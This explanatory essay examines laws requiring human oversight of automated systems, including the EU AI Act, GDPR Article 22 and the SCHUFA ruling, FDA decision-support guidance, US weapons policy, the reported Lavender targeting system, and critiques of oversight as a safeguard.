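Some laws require organizations to have a person oversee a system. Others lift restrictions on a system if a person makes the decision, which gives organizations a reason to claim that someone does, even if that person never disagrees with the system. Both kinds of law treat the person as a safeguard but require little evidence that the safeguard works.

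### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets the rules for human oversight of *high-risk* systems. These include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

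- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

None of these rules apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but that July the EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators' reasons, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, were that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system model already on the market by the relevant date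 can stay on sale without meeting the rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already protects people equally well, so that parts of the Act, possibly including Article 14, need not apply in full.

Even once the rules apply, Article 14 doesn't limit how many of the system's errors an overseer may miss. To address automation bias, developers only have to enable overseers to stay aware of it, and people who know about the bias can still miss errors. The Act's separate training rule requires organizations to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the July amendments make clear that they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

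In Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's experiment, people did better when they had to choose from a shortlist than when they could go outside it. Such a strict list may conflict with Article 14, because the overseer has to be able to disregard the output. A designer might comply by letting people switch the list off in a particular case, as Straitouri and colleagues recommend for extreme circumstances. But if people use the switch freely, the system is in practice a lenient one, where they can choose options outside the list.

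Stricter rules apply to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a store's camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the system's operator and both to work for the same organization. Article 14 doesn't expressly require the second person to be unaware of the first's conclusion, so it may permit the kind of check that failed in the Mayfield case. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The wrongful arrests that followed face searches all came from police work, so a waiver could remove the rule where false matches do some of the worst harm.

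*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that the usual compliance tests can't easily check. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but confirming that the overseer improves decisions takes much more work. In the earlier retraining example, people helped because they corrected 20 errors and changed only 10 right answers to wrong ones in every 1,000 cases. An organization would need more than 2,000 cases with known right answers to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this improvement at the conventional 5% significance threshold.

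### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

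The word "solely" gives organizations a reason to put a person at the end of an automated process. In guidelines finalized in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement counts only if someone with the authority and competence to change the decision reviews it, and that a token gesture isn't enough.

A case against the German credit agency SCHUFA tested whether the agency or the lender makes the decision. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its general method for calculating scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

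The EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected that division of roles in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain a loan refusal properly, because the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

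According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the result rests on the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that calculating such scores is prohibited unless an exception applies, and the German court had serious doubts about the national law that might provide one. The CJEU did not rule that OQ's score was wrong or that she should have received the loan.

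The judgment leaves open the difficult case of a loan officer who examines every file carefully and still agrees with the score nearly every time, because the score is usually right. To find out whether the score determined those decisions, a court would need to know what the officer would have decided without it, which the rate of agreement alone can't show.

The judgment concerned credit scores, not hiring, but the court's reasoning could also matter for shortlists. If software picks ten of 500 job applicants, and a manager interviews those ten and hires one, the software alone has rejected the other 490. For them, the shortlist looks very much like an automated decision.

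Article 22 may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text among the member states seemed to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, coverage by the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

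### Medical software that leaves the decision to a clinician

In the United States, a clinician's involvement can take medical software out of device regulation altogether. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose or treat disease, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

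1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or certain signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

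The first criterion rules out any program meant to analyze scans, like those of the woman with the blind eye, no matter how many diagnoses it lists. For a program that works from written records, the outcome depends largely on how the FDA interprets the other criteria. Its guidance isn't legally binding, but developers rely on it to judge whether they need the agency's permission to sell their software.

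The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced that revision on January 29. The table summarizes how *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the 2022 text with the January 6 revision.

| | 2022 guidance | January 6, 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation instead of a list of options | Regulated as a device | Still fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
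| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails the third criterion | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules for some scores |
| Automation bias | Discussed under the third criterion | Discussed under the fourth, on independent review |

The distinction between a list and a single answer had been unpopular. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The agency kept its overall approach but chose not to enforce it in some cases. Gonzalez and Newberger note that it can therefore reverse that choice later.

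In 2022 the FDA in effect treated a list of recommendations as a sign that the clinician was making the decision. The experiments give this little support. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial did better with one diagnosis and its reasoning than with five ranked diagnoses. A developer could also make a single recommendation look like a list by adding a few weak alternatives. But a list at least shows doctors that there are other possibilities.

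The 2026 policy depends on someone judging that only one option is clinically appropriate. Arnold & Porter's *FDA cuts red tape on clinical decision support software* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". If the developer makes that judgment when writing the software, the doctor may never see the options the developer ruled out.

Time also affects whether a doctor can review a recommendation. The FDA would not enforce the rules for a program that estimates the risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would require a review before sale if the program predicted such an event within the next 24 hours. The FDA has removed time-critical decisions from the tests under the third criterion, but Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns developers not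 to misread this change, because the FDA's examples still treat software for such decisions as a device.

Developers meet the fourth criterion mainly by providing information. The FDA recommends that they describe the software's inputs and underlying algorithm in plain language, and in 2026 it asked for less detail than before, partly to avoid overloading users. But a doctor who knows how a program works in general may still be unable to tell when it is wrong about a particular patient. The law students who reviewed default judgments could check each recommendation because it linked to evidence in the case file. The criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to do, so a developer can meet it without showing that doctors catch the software's mistakes.

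### People who approve machine-nominated targets

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't set one level for every weapon or require a person to approve every strike. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. The directive also requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions.

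A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, and it doesn't need this senior approval. It can find potential targets, show them to the operator and help set priorities, provided the operator keeps control of the selection. Choosing from a machine's list of targets is therefore enough to avoid the stricter review. The definition doesn't specify how long the operator must spend on each target or what independent information they need.

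The best-known account of people approving machine-nominated targets comes from Israel, which the US directive doesn't bind. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham's *Lavender*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on an Israeli military system of that name. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said the army had used it in Gaza after Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, to rate how likely individuals were to be militants. They said the system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to them, the army had examined a sample of several hundred and found the system about 90% accurate before approving its widespread use.

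The Israeli military disputed the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to verify independently that each target was lawful. The two sides disagree about whether the system nominated people and whether anyone properly checked its output. Outsiders can't resolve this without records of individual decisions, which the military has not published.

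If the officers' account is right, their check could catch very few of the system's errors. If 10% of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly, about 3,700 were not militants, and checking a target's sex would identify only the women among them. One source defended the machine, saying it was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Even if grief impairs a soldier's judgment, that would not justify spending only 20 seconds on a check.

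International humanitarian law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, but if they had time for a fuller check and skipped it, a person's approval wouldn't by itself satisfy this duty.

### What critics say about oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimize faulty tools. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and so avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that their planned form of oversight works,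 and then let the public review the plan.

This would reverse the usual burden of proof. The agency would have to show in advance that oversight works, instead of an injured person having to show that it failed. Such proof may take thousands of cases. A large tax authority could collect that many, but a small town might have to rely on tests done elsewhere, with different staff and more or less time per case.

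Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price II, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), object that lawmakers often put a person into a system without deciding what the person is for. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, keeping things running when the system fails, explaining decisions, protecting people's dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. These roles need different working conditions. A loan officer who has to catch errors needs time and independent information, while one who has to explain refusals needs to know how the system scored the applicant. A bank can truthfully report that a human makes the decision even if it meets neither of these needs.

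The responsible person may also be blamed for a system they hardly controlled. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, suddenly in control, reacted wrongly. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them with little practice flying by hand in such conditions.

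A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a list could be in the same position. Even if the hospital allows four minutes per patient and the software leaves out the right disease, the doctor still signs the record. Blaming the doctor is sometimes fair, because some doctors do ignore clear evidence against a suggestion. A fair inquiry would have to ask how often other doctors made the same mistake with the same software and time limit.

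Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight is important but unreliable, and argues that rules like Article 14 focus too much on one person and one machine. Professionals learn partly by asking colleagues, and an AI that seems certain may discourage them from asking. Banks therefore wants oversight to include the relationships between professionals, developers and the people affected. The argument is theoretical, but it fits cases like the child-welfare workers', who discuss calls with supervisors.

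### Reasons for a human decision besides accuracy

There can be good reasons to have a person decide even if a machine would make fewer mistakes, but much of this criticism assumes that the person is there to reduce errors.

One reason for requiring a human decision-maker is accountability, since a court can question an official about why they acted and punish one who acted in bad faith. Opponents can reply that an organization can be liable for its machine's decisions without having an employee make them, which would also avoid Elish's problem. That may work well for compensation, but it works less well when someone needs a decision reconsidered quickly, because a liable company may still employ nobody with the authority to reconsider it.

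Another reason is that people should be able to contest decisions about them. OQ believed some of SCHUFA's entries were wrong, and to make a useful case she needed to know how they had affected her score. A person who listens to such objections may learn something that wasn't in the data, so the right to contest a decision can also reduce errors. An organization could let a machine decide first and have people hear only the objections, which would give them more time for each one but help only those who object. The 490 applicants whom the software rejected might never learn that no human had looked at their applications.

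Dignity is a reason to have a human decide, and it doesn't depend on the outcome. Someone facing prison or the loss of a child may reasonably want to be heard by a person who understands what that would mean, even if a machine would be right slightly more often. But the additional errors may harm other people. In the first section's invented example, keeping the person meant 35 fewer right answers in every 1,000 cases. A defendant might accept that to get a hearing, but few patients would accept 35 more missed diagnoses to be diagnosed by a human. A doctor can still explain a machine's diagnosis, hear the patient's doubts and discuss what to do next.

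A person isn't heard if the reviewer spends 20 seconds on their file, and can't contest a decision if the reviewer lacks the power to change it. Regulators could ask for evidence, such as how long reviewers spend on each objection and how often they change the result. If reviewers never change it, the original decisions may all have been right, or the reviewers may have no real authority. Having independent reviewers rehear a random sample of rejected objections would help to tell which.
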